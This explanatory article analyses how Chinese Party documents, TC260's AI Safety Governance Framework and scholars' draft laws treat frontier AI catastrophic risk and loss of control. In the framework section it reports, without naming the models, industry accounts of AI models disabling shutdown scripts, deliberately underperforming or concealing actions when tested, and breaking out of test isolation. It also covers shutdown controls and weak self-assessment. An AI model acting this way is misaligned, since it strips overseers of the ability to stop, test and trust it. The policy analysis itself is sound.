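# Frontier AI and catastrophic risk in Chinese AI law proposals and official documents

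## What Party and government documents say about extreme AI risk

China has no single national law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI through general laws, ministry rules and technical standards, most of which deal with everyday matters such as illegal content, personal data and fraud. Since 2024 the Chinese Communist Party and the state have also made a series of statements about AI safety. Some of these touch on catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties, national disruption or worse. They mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The most relevant scenario here is loss of control (失控), in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it.

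A warning in a Party journal can have quite different consequences for a company than a statutory clause with the same wording, so the rank of each text needs to be established first.

### Which texts bind whom

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws. Only the constitution ranks above these laws, and only a law can create a crime. The State Council, the cabinet, issues regulations that must conform to the laws. Ministries and bodies of similar standing, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issue rules that rank below those regulations. Ministry rules also bind companies, but a ministry may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or a State Council measure.

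| Text | Who issues it | Does it bind a developer? | Example touching AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law, with AI safety language since its 2025 revision |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes | Network data security regulations |
| Ministry rule | CAC and other ministries | Yes, with limited penalties | 2023 measures on generative AI services |
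| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities | Yes | Labelling of AI-generated content |
| Voluntary standard or technical document | Standards authorities and committees | Not by itself | AI Safety Governance Framework |

The voluntary standards in the bottom row carry more weight than they appear to, because a regulator can use them to judge whether a service complies with a binding rule. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, gives the example of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which followed the CAC's measures on generative AI by spelling out how to build a training dataset free of politically sensitive material. The table leaves out plans, opinions and guidelines, which instruct officials. A company that ignores one of these faces a penalty only if a law or rule provides for one.

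Party decisions are also outside this ranking, but they steer every level of it. Formally, they bind Party organisations and members. Since Party members run the ministries and the legislature, a line in a decision works as an assignment to them. The CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) says that Party leadership covers the whole process of reform and that officials are to see that the results are "elevated to law in a timely manner". The current Five-Year Plan began as a Party proposal, which the Central Committee adopted in October 2025. The proposal called for stronger AI governance and better laws, policies and ethical guidelines, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. The state's plan, with provisions on the same subjects, came out at the NPC's annual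 session the following March.

Translation also makes these documents harder to interpret, because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "AI safety" for dangers that arise from the system itself and "AI security" for protection against attackers, or for threats to the state, so a translator's choice can change the apparent meaning. In a single item, the official English version of the 2024 resolution translates *anquan* as "security" for the public, "safety" for workplaces, food and drugs, and "biosafety and biosecurity" for biology, where the translators evidently wanted both meanings. Interpret: China's translated excerpts from the Party's study guide, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, render the same Chinese phrase as "AI safety" in the heading of a question and "AI security" in the answer.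 An English reader therefore learns little by counting mentions of "AI safety". The harms a text names and the context in which the phrase appears are better evidence of what it means.

### The Third Plenum decision

The Central Committee has some 200 full members and meets in plenary session about once a year. The third plenum of each five-year term traditionally deals with economic reform, and the one in 1978 began the opening of the Chinese economy. The most recent third plenum met from 15 to 18 July 2024 and adopted the resolution, also known as the Third Plenum decision. According to Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, the resolution contains 300 reform measures and mentions AI four times: as a strategic industry, as a subject for international cooperation, in a passage on managing the internet, and in a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial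 intelligence". A more literal translation of the Chinese (建立人工智能安全监管制度) would be "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The promise has no separate deadline, so it falls under the general deadline for the resolution's reforms, which is 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic.

Bit Wise quotes Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, calling the language "the clearest indication we've seen" that the top leadership had become worried about AI safety and intended to act on it. The China Media Project also saw AI safety moving rapidly up the Party's agenda. It noted that prominent Chinese scientists and members of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership of about two dozen people, had spoken in the preceding months of AI's possibly disastrous effects on humanity.

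Does the promise concern extreme risk, then, or is it a general one about public order and information security?

The sentence's position favours the first view to some extent. It is in item 51, in the chapter on national security, after passages on major public emergencies, disaster relief, industrial accidents and biological risks. The Central Committee dealt with online content separately in item 40, on cyberspace, where it put generative AI beside the protection of minors and the management of public opinion. If it had wanted only tighter control of what chatbots produce, item 40 would have been enough. The verb also gives the first view some support. In item 51, the Central Committee mostly calls for improving, refining or strengthening existing systems, but for AI it calls for instituting one, although the CAC already had rules for algorithms and generative AI in force.

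The rest of the wording, however, is evidence against reading item 51 as a reference to extreme risk. The item does not mention any AI risk, including loss of control or mass casualties. The same sentence begins with cybersecurity, and the list before it includes food and medicines, which are routinely inspected.

Two publishing houses, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, compiled the study guide to help members understand and carry out the resolution. It is therefore good evidence of how the Party wanted its officials to read the phrase, though it cannot add to the resolution and does not settle what the phrase means. The answer to Question 97, on why China needs the new system, gives three grounds: the speed of AI development, the needs of the economy, and China's wish to take part in and lead global governance. The risks listed are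 changes in employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations, with effects on government, economic security and social stability.

That list includes no catastrophes. But the compilers also warn of security risks that are hard to foresee, reject the old pattern of developing first and governing later, and call for prevention. They say AI concerns the fate of all mankind, and cite the British AI safety summit of 2023 as a precedent. A regulator could find support in these passages for acting on extreme risk, but could find more for confining the work to jobs, privacy and stability.

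The general reading fits the text better. The Central Committee committed the state to building a new oversight system but did not specify what it should cover, so the system may address extreme risk but does not have to. The Committee did not promise a statute for AI oversight, though in the same resolution it explicitly promised a law promoting the private sector, which the legislature passed in April 2025. An "oversight system" can consist entirely of ministry rules and standards. This would fit what the China Media Project describes as China's method of "small incisions", a preference for narrow instruments over one comprehensive AI act. The resolution requires officials to build the system by 2029 but creates no duties for developers.

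### From the Politburo to the Five-Year Plan

In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions the leaders hear a lecture and Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, gives remarks. The remarks have no legal form, but they carry great political authority and officials treat them as guidance. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, finds that the plan for 2026–2030 closely mirrors Xi's language from the session. The plan, released in March 2026, calls for managing risk over the full life cycle of AI, with safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

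This is the vocabulary of disaster management, as in item 51. The plan is much less clear about what the emergencies might be. The only concrete risks the newsletter found in it are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". An emergency response system seems excessive for a privacy breach, and the planners may well have had larger events in mind, but they did not name any. The newsletter suggests, plausibly, that general mechanisms suit a document that has to last five years. Because the plan is so general, nobody can cite it as an official finding that frontier models might cause a catastrophe.

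The plan does anticipate more powerful systems. It calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", but translation is again a problem. The Chinese term can mean "artificial general intelligence", with the associations that phrase has in English, or merely AI of a general kind.

A Five-Year Plan is among the most authoritative policy documents in China and shapes budgets, regulators' priorities and officials' incentives. Under this one, government bodies are to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments and improve the relevant laws. The CAC already applies both measures to developers, under rules it designed mainly for services that can influence public opinion. A stricter version might one day include tests for dangerous capabilities, but such tests are not part of the plan as the newsletter describes it.

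Other speakers at the March meetings were more explicit. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin and a delegate to the national advisory body that meets alongside the NPC, warned that AI with "superhuman" capabilities and wide permissions could escape human control. The industry minister told the press that AI must remain under the control of people. The minister's remark carries more official weight than a delegate's warning, which commits no one else, but "control" here may mean only that people should decide how to use AI.

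### Xi's speech in Shanghai

The phrase is just as ambiguous when the Party's top leader uses it. In July 2026, Xi said in his opening speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". He also urged close attention to both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times.

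Human control can mean that a person, not a machine, is responsible for decisions such as firing a weapon or refusing a loan. It can also mean that people must remain technically able to stop a system that resists them. Xi's reference to derivative risks at least allows the second reading, because TC260's framework uses that term for AI's wider effects on society, including possible escape from human control. Reuters links the speech to this concern and treats it as the point at which the concern reached China's highest political messaging. That seems right as to rank, since no one in the system outranks Xi. But the occasion was diplomatic, and the speech's four headings covered open innovation, risk awareness, exchange between civilisations and global governance. The speech placed no obligation on developers. Its most direct effect is on Chinese officials, who can now cite Xi when they propose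 controls.

Two months earlier, in May 2026, the CAC and other bodies had issued guidelines that come closer to imposing an obligation. They cover AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with much more autonomy than a chatbot. Reuters reports that the guidelines require developers to become better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and that they list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These provisions give companies engineering tasks, but they are still only guidelines, and "operational loss of control" can include failures that threaten no one's life, such as an agent deleting the wrong database.

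Officials are also concerned about a quite different extreme risk. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could gravely endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and called for comprehensively strengthening AI *anquan*. "Security" is clearly the right translation here, because the danger comes from a foreign model that does what its user wants.

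### The Qiushi essay

The plainest statement on human survival appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal. In a paragraph on cross-border risks, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原 [Qing Yuan], 2026) lists deepfakes, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay finds it even more alarming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations, and that this could even lead to grave risks to human survival.

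The passage describes both the harm and how it could come about, so its meaning depends little on how *anquan* is translated. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan judged it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Reuters notes that an expert commentary on the CAC's website had already spoken of loss-of-control risks threatening human survival, so the change was that the idea now appeared in a more authoritative publication.

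The extent of that standing is open to dispute. jacquesthibs cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and adds that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. On 27 November the journal's website, 求是网, repeated the passage word for word in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), so the editors did not regard the warning as a mistake. But an editor's approval carries less authority than a decision by the Central Committee, and neither version contains instructions for ministries or companies.

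The measures the essay proposes are also milder than the risks it describes. Qing Yuan adopts Xi's formula about human control and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, nearly the same list as in the Five-Year Plan. The essay calls for safety red lines that no one may cross, but does not specify them, and for room for industry to experiment. It does not call for slowing development. It recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It mentions joint risk assessment, the obvious place for governments to deal with a model that escapes its constraints, only as one of the areas where distrust between the major powers has made cooperation hard.

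## The official AI Safety Governance Framework and its list of risks

The *Qiushi* essay covers extreme risk in one paragraph, without technical detail. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, covers it in much more detail in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has revised every September since 2024 under the guidance of the CAC. The committee's list of risks has included loss of control and weapons of mass destruction from the start. Its treatment of loss of control has changed most, from a sentence about the future to a discussion that includes things models have reportedly done.

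### A yardstick without legal force

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each time during China's national cybersecurity week. It worked on version 3.0 with a state institute for cyberspace research, a technical centre of the CAC, other research bodies and companies, according to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). The CAC's notice on version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls that version a "technical document" of the committee, so a developer who ignores it breaks no law. Geopolitechs thinks this suits the CAC, which has not rushed to write new binding rules since its measures on generative AI and maintains its influence through the yearly updates.

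Version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory, but regulators can use it to judge a company's conduct, according to Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law. He said this in an interview with state television, which is in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). Wen also expects companies that follow the framework to win more trust from users.

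TC260 sorts risks by their origin. Inherent risks come from flaws in the model, the algorithm, the training data or the computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use AI badly or maliciously, or when a system goes wrong in use. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and pressure on electricity supplies. The English contents page of 3.0 uses both "secondary" and "derivative" for this last group. Version 1.0 had only inherent and application risks, although Geopolitechs says it had all three groups. TC260 added derivative risks in 2.0, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

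Each group of risks has its own set of technical countermeasures, followed by governance measures and by guidelines for people who develop, deploy, operate or use AI. Some countermeasures only loosely match their risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists as an inherent risk that foreign export restrictions will cut off supplies of chips and software, and the matching advice is to "fully consider" the security of the supply chain. Version 3.0 still lists this risk, in the same group as models that refuse to shut down, and the term *anquan* covers both because it means both "safety" and "security".

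### Loss of control, from forecast to reported behaviour

In version 1.0, TC260 gave loss of control one sentence, at the end of its list of risks. It wrote that AI might one day acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". TC260 classed this as an ethical risk of AI applications and listed it after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children.

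A year later, TC260 kept the scenario in version 2.0 and added a way it could begin. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the new passage, in which the committee says it cannot rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond anyone's expectations. If capabilities grow gradually, officials can tighten the rules as warning signs appear, but a sudden leap could leave them no time to do so.

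TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles and added an appendix on trustworthy AI that puts human control first. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis by Sheehan and Singer (2025), the appendix recommends a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", the committee proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let people cut a system off at once.

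Chinese experts close to the process treated these additions as important. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which Wang called a "major leap". Wang also listed the long-term survival of humanity among the things the framework protects. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. This overstates the change, since both of Hong's examples, weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, were already in 1.0. But the committee had turned the last and most speculative entry in its list of risks into a principle for the whole document, which makes officials who draft standards from the framework more likely to act on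 it.

The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), moves from forecasting risks to describing incidents. A box in the document describes three kinds of behaviour. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script after a user told them to shut down, then continued their task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some models also tried to raise their test scores by exploiting flaws in the test environment, breaking out of isolation and entering real systems outside it.

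TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and does not identify the models or laboratories, so the box is not independent evidence that the incidents happened. It does show that a committee under the CAC takes the reports seriously enough to include them in its list of risks. The committee says such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt a system, and makes safety tests less reliable. Both conclusions bear on its own earlier advice. The one-click control in 2.0 is of little use against a model that can edit the script the control runs, and a model that hides its abilities in tests can pass an assessment it should fail.

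The framework used to address loss of control in one place, but version 3.0 spreads the relevant passages across the preface, the principles and all three groups of risks.

| Concern | Where TC260 puts it in 3.0 |
|---|---|
| AI that improves itself faster and faster | Preface |
| Shared norms on catastrophic risk | Introduction to the governance principles |
| Agents whose behaviour gets out of control | Principle 1.5, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control |
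| Refusing shutdown, hiding abilities in tests, breaking out of isolation | Inherent risk: model safety (2.1.1) |
| An agent that starts a cyberattack by itself to complete a legitimate task | Application risk: cybersecurity (2.2.3) |
| AI that escapes human control | Derivative risk, in the introduction to part 2 |

The most consequential move is in the fourth row, where TC260 now lists resistance to shutdown as an inherent flaw of the model, beside hallucination and weak guardrails. This makes loss of control a problem for the engineers who build the model. When TC260 treated it as an ethical question for the future, no one in particular was responsible for it. The drawback is that a developer worried about a single scenario, in which a model deceives its testers, escapes and attacks outside systems, now has to piece together a response from several lists of countermeasures.

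The committee's most far-reaching statement in 3.0 is in the preface, where it says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models improve themselves recursively. It says that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control. Version 2.0 described the leap in intelligence only as a future possibility. The principles in 3.0 include risks to human survival and development among those that call for timely measures, while the corresponding passage in 1.0 covered only national security, the public interest and individual rights.

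TC260's response to catastrophic risk is more tentative. It wants to "actively study" norms that could gain consensus, so the norms do not exist yet, and the same sentence is mostly about healthy development and benefits to humanity. Principle 1.5 is firmer. It calls for the same measures as the later *Qiushi* essay, from laws to emergency response, and adopts Xi's formula about human control. But the danger it names is misbehaviour by agents, which is also the risk on which the committee has done the most practical work. The longest appendix of 3.0, at about nine pages, is a scheme for managing the risks of agents, and the CAC had already issued guidelines on agents in May. Most failures of agents are far from catastrophic, but measures against them, such as tight limits on what a system may access, could still help against a more dangerous model.

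### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

The framework's other extreme risk comes from users with bad intentions and does not require a leap in AI's intelligence. In version 1.0, TC260 already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Analysts usually refer to CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but TC260's lists include missiles and omit radiological weapons. The committee classified the risk as an application risk, under the misuse of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

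Version 2.0 of the framework explains how the danger arises. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons, and some systems can also look up documents while they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). Extremists or terrorists could combine the two to acquire know-how and even to produce and use a weapon. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge in training.

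The phrase "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons in the passage's heading can mislead an English reader. It refers to knowledge getting out of control, while the AI system does exactly what its user asks. A search of the document for "loss of control" would therefore mix up this danger with that of an AI system escaping human control, which needs different precautions.

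TC260 proposes that developers strictly select their training data to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This countermeasure is in 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer note, but TC260 had already recommended it in nearly the same words in 1.0. In 1.0 it also advised developers to get better at tracing how AI systems are ultimately used, to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction.

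For a frontier model developer, the data rule would mean filtering an enormous body of text before training. Deciding what to remove is the hard part, because a paper on how a virus spreads can help a vaccine researcher as well as a terrorist, and a model trained without any such papers would be a poor assistant in medicine. Filtering also does nothing about retrieval, the second route TC260 describes, because a model can look up the removed information when it is used.

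Tracing end use has a different weakness, because a company can see what users ask a model only when it runs the model on its own servers. It cannot do this for copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Many leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models. TC260 recognises part of the difficulty in 3.0, noting that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open models and that developers cannot repair every copy once a flaw is found. It also notes that outsiders find the safety rules of closed models hard to check. If anything, the difficulty of controlling open-weight models makes it more important to exclude dangerous data from their training, since it is harder for a user to teach a model what it never learned than to remove a refusal.

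The 新华网 notice on 3.0 mentions an update of the risks and countermeasures in general terms, but nothing specific about these weapons. Version 3.0 clearly changes the treatment of cyberweapons. Version 1.0 listed them in the same clause as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as something AI could help a malicious person build. They are now in a separate subsection on cybersecurity, where TC260 warns that attackers can launch complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, that defences based on fixed rules may fail, and that an agent may form the intention to attack by itself. TC260 says that in serious cases this could cause a large-scale incident without any warning. The risk involves both misuse and loss of control, since the same capability is dangerous whether the idea of attacking comes from a person or from the system.

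### How the framework would grade a frontier model

Regulators cannot tell from a list of risks alone which systems need the strictest treatment. In version 1.0, the committee proposed classifying and grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and setting up testing according to the level of risk, as LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* reports. Version 2.0 introduced a scheme for grading the risks themselves by three criteria: the application scenario (what people use the system for), the level of intelligence and the scale of use. Its five grades, in SESEC's translation, are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Under the principles of version 3.0, the response should match the grade, and the three criteria remain, followed by an "and so on" that leaves room for others.

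Suppose a developer has a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than any human team, but lets only 200 of its own researchers use it. On an invented scale from one to five, the model might score five for level of intelligence, one for scale of use and two for scenario, since internal research looks fairly harmless beside running a power grid or diagnosing patients.

The model's grade then depends on how the regulator combines the scores. The average is about 2.7, which would put the model near the middle grade, considerable risk. If the regulator uses the highest score instead, the same model is an extremely serious risk. SESEC's account of the scheme includes no weights or cut-offs that would determine the grade. Sheehan and Singer, who find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", note that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it to their own field.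 A general-purpose model belongs to no sector, so it could end up covered by none of them.

Scale is a sensible criterion for the harms that Chinese regulators have dealt with so far, since a false report does more damage if a hundred million people read it. But the number of users is a poor guide to the risk of loss of control, because one copy of a model is enough to cause it. The incidents in 3.0 in which models hid their abilities or broke out of isolation took place in test environments, where a model may have no ordinary users. The national standard that TC260 began to prepare after 2.0 reflects the same way of thinking. Its title refers to classifying and grading AI *applications*, and a model still in training is not yet an application.

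But the grading criteria include the level of intelligence, which is unusual in Chinese AI regulation. Most rules have been based on what a service does and how many people it reaches. A regulator could therefore justify putting a powerful but little-used model in the top grade. The grade alone would not create any legal duties, whereas the "critical AI" category in a 2024 scholars' draft law is meant to do so.

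### Does the framework limit what developers may do?

In October 2025, a month after version 2.0 came out, Sheehan and Singer interpreted the framework as non-binding guidance that could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. They expected China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. In their view, it is aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, not foreign governments. They took its technical detail as a sign that Beijing might be giving "real weight" to talk of safety that had been mostly symbolic, while still putting development first.

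Sheehan and Singer have good evidence for the link to standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by that autumn. Ten days after version 2.0 was released, the committee invited organisations to help write the grading standard. But labelling concerns content, and Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. TC260's speed on labelling is therefore weak evidence that it will move quickly on loss of control, where the tests are less mature and the political demand is newer.

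They also somewhat overstate how much changed in 2.0, since 1.0 already covered misuse for weapons, the exclusion of dangerous training data and the escape of AI from human control. Version 2.0 added the explanation, the principle and the grading. They are probably right about the intended audience of 3.0 as well, since TC260 again released it at the domestic cybersecurity week, although the committee now also names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for agreeing on global rules.

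Developers need to know whether the framework contains a capability threshold, a compulsory evaluation or a point at which development must stop. The framework is guidance, so it cannot make any of these obligatory, but it could set them out for a later law to adopt. Such a provision could resemble a company safety policy that bars the sale of a model able to help a novice build a biological weapon unless certain protections are in place.

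Version 3.0 of the framework only begins to define thresholds. Its principles make intelligence a criterion for grading but do not tie it to a test score, an amount of computing power or a particular ability.

Evaluations get more attention. In 2.0 the committee called for "establishing an AI safety assessment system", and a year later officials were still describing the gaps. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the framework focuses on") reports that Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said at the release of 3.0 that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the cyberspace research institute that helped write 3.0, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators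 review them and make spot checks.

That would be a workable structure for testing frontier models. Guardrail tests could show whether a model refuses to help with a weapon. But neither official mentioned testing whether a model can resist shutdown or conceal its abilities, behaviour that TC260 had just put on its list of risks. A company's self-assessment is also the weakest check on a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

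The circuit breakers in 2.0 are meant for systems already running and do not cover when a company should end a training run or hold back a release. The principles of 3.0 include timely measures against risks to human survival but do not specify who would take them or on what evidence, and they call the promotion of innovation the "first priority". Wen Yuheng describes the general approach in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), writing that the level of precaution should follow the risks people identify as innovation proceeds. Version 3.0 describes a model breaking out of its test environment, but if this happened, the framework would not require the developer to stop training the model.

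## How the scholars' draft laws treat advanced AI

A duty to stop training a dangerous model would have to come from a binding text, most obviously a national AI law. Three groups of Chinese academics have each drafted one. Their proposals have no official standing, and scholars' drafts don't always shape the final law. In the early 2000s, a government office asked a team of scholars to work on a personal information law. The team finished a draft in 2005, but the project stalled for years, and little of the text survives in the law that took effect in 2021, according to Webster and Zhou in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a 2023 forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Other scholars' drafts have fed directly into legislation.

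### A permit before training

In August 2023, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui published version 1.0 of a Model Law. Version 1.1 followed on 7 September, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). A wider group of experts, including government advisers on AI legislation, published version 2.0 in April 2024 and kept the central mechanism, a negative list, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). This section discusses the articles of version 1.0, as translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

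Under Articles 23 and 24, a company needs a permit from the national AI regulator before it develops or provides any product or service on the negative list. For anything else, the provider only has to file basic information and a safety self-assessment within ten working days of launch. To get a permit, a company must be established in mainland China, have a Chinese citizen in charge, employ specialists in human supervision, and have technical safeguards and an emergency plan. The regulator has 45 days to decide on a complete application and can take ten more. If technical improvements change the risk, the company must apply again.

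The permit's main advantage for frontier safety is that it is required before development begins. A model can attack another system while still in the laboratory, and a check at launch would come too late to prevent that.

But the permit helps only if frontier models are on the list, which the regulator would write later. Under Article 23, the regulator would consider how important an AI system is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, stole or misused it. The harm criterion easily covers a stolen model that helps terrorists. It doesn't cover a model that evades its developers without outside help, because it is limited to things people do to a system, although the regulator could still list such a model for its economic importance.

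Contributors to the DigiChina forum noticed the gap in the criteria. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organisation behind the translation, found the draft "hazy" about which capabilities count as high risk. The vagueness is probably a bigger problem for frontier safety than for industry. Article 73 requires the regulator to publish the list six months before the law takes effect, which would give companies time to object to entries. But nobody has a commercial reason to complain that the list omits models able to resist shutdown.

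A new National AI Office (Article 12) would be the regulator, meant to prevent several agencies from claiming the same authority. Shi doubted that creating an office would be enough. The personal information law made the CAC the coordinator for privacy, yet supervision remained split among several ministries. Shi therefore thought the new office would need its own powers of investigation and enforcement, and that legislators would have to limit those of the existing agencies. Qiheng Chen, another contributor, asked which harms from AI existing laws cannot handle. Loss of control seems to be one, since it falls within no ministry's sector.

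Article 43 adds duties for every developer of a foundation model, a large model that can be adapted to many uses, whether or not the model is on the list. The developer must manage risks to national security and the public, set rules for companies that build on the model, and stop serving those that seriously break the law. It must also set up an independent body, composed mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. This body might notice incidents that the developer would prefer not to disclose, but the drafters gave it no power to stop a training run and no duty to inform the regulator. They also did not define "foundation model".

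Article 4 states as a principle that people must always be able to supervise and control AI. Article 50 requires providers on the negative list to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while a system runs autonomously. Zhou saw these two articles, along with Article 43, as a sign that Chinese and foreign experts were converging on frontier risk. Johanna Costigan, a writer on China, praised the same draft for dealing with present problems instead of worst-case scenarios. Both readings are partly right, because the drafters included controls that would help with an extreme risk but never named such a risk.

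The general principle of human control is weaker than it looks because Article 61, which penalizes breaches of Articles 34 to 51, does not cover it. Article 61 also leaves out the duty in Article 33 to test a system before use. These omissions may be a drafting error, since the draft has a wrong cross-reference elsewhere. Article 63, on operating without a permit, cites Article 32, which is about answering questions from the public, when the intended reference must be Article 24.

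### Critical AI and the size of a model

The scholars' draft *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) drops the general permit, so a developer would need a licence only where another law or regulation requires one. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published it in March 2024 with six co-drafters, five from other universities and one from a state research academy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, contrast the centralised and precautionary Model Law with the draft's more flexible system of tiers.

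The upper tier is critical AI. Under Article 50, this includes AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as a power grid, and AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity. It also includes foundation models that reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". Compute is the amount of calculation that went into the model, and parameters are the numbers it learned in training. Other laws and State Council regulations can add categories.

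The scale test could cover a frontier model that has no particular use yet, but it gives no figures and joins its three levels with "and". If a model has to reach all three, a company could train the largest model in the country and keep it outside the category by letting only its own staff use it. TC260 also uses scale of use to grade risk, so it could miss the same kind of model. The test would be better if either compute or a dangerous capability were enough. The State Council could still fix this without amending the law, by adding to the category models that pass a certain threshold in tests for dangerous capabilities.

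The provider of a critical AI system would have to register within seven working days of receiving the authorities' notice. Developers and providers would have to set up a security management body and name a responsible person to the regulator. They would also have to assess risks at least once a year, prepare an emergency plan, tell users about risks they discover and report incidents to the regulator (Articles 52 to 56). The authorities could test critical systems at random and hold emergency drills. In an emergency, a company "may" interrupt the system, but must resume it promptly once the risk has passed. The drafters evidently had in mind services that people depend on, where a long interruption would itself cause harm.

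Article 77 sets a separate rule for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Developers must ensure safety through "value alignment and other technical means", meaning methods that make a system's behaviour fit human values. They must also conduct regular safety assessments that reflect the system's capabilities and report the results to the regulator.

The draft defines the Chinese term for AGI, which is ambiguous in the Five-Year Plan, as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that can be applied in many fields. Today's leading chatbots would arguably qualify, which makes the article more useful than its English heading suggests. The article sets no threshold for size or number of users, so it could also cover a model that falls outside the definition of critical AI. But the drafters did not specify what a model must pass, or what the regulator should do when one fails.

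Article 82 sets the heaviest fine for a company at 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. The Model Law sets it at 50 million yuan or 4 percent. For a developer with a turnover of 10 billion yuan, the percentages come to 500 million and 400 million yuan. Both drafts also allow the authorities to suspend a company's business for serious violations. The 2024 draft adds a temporary ban from senior posts for the managers responsible.

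### The exemption for open models

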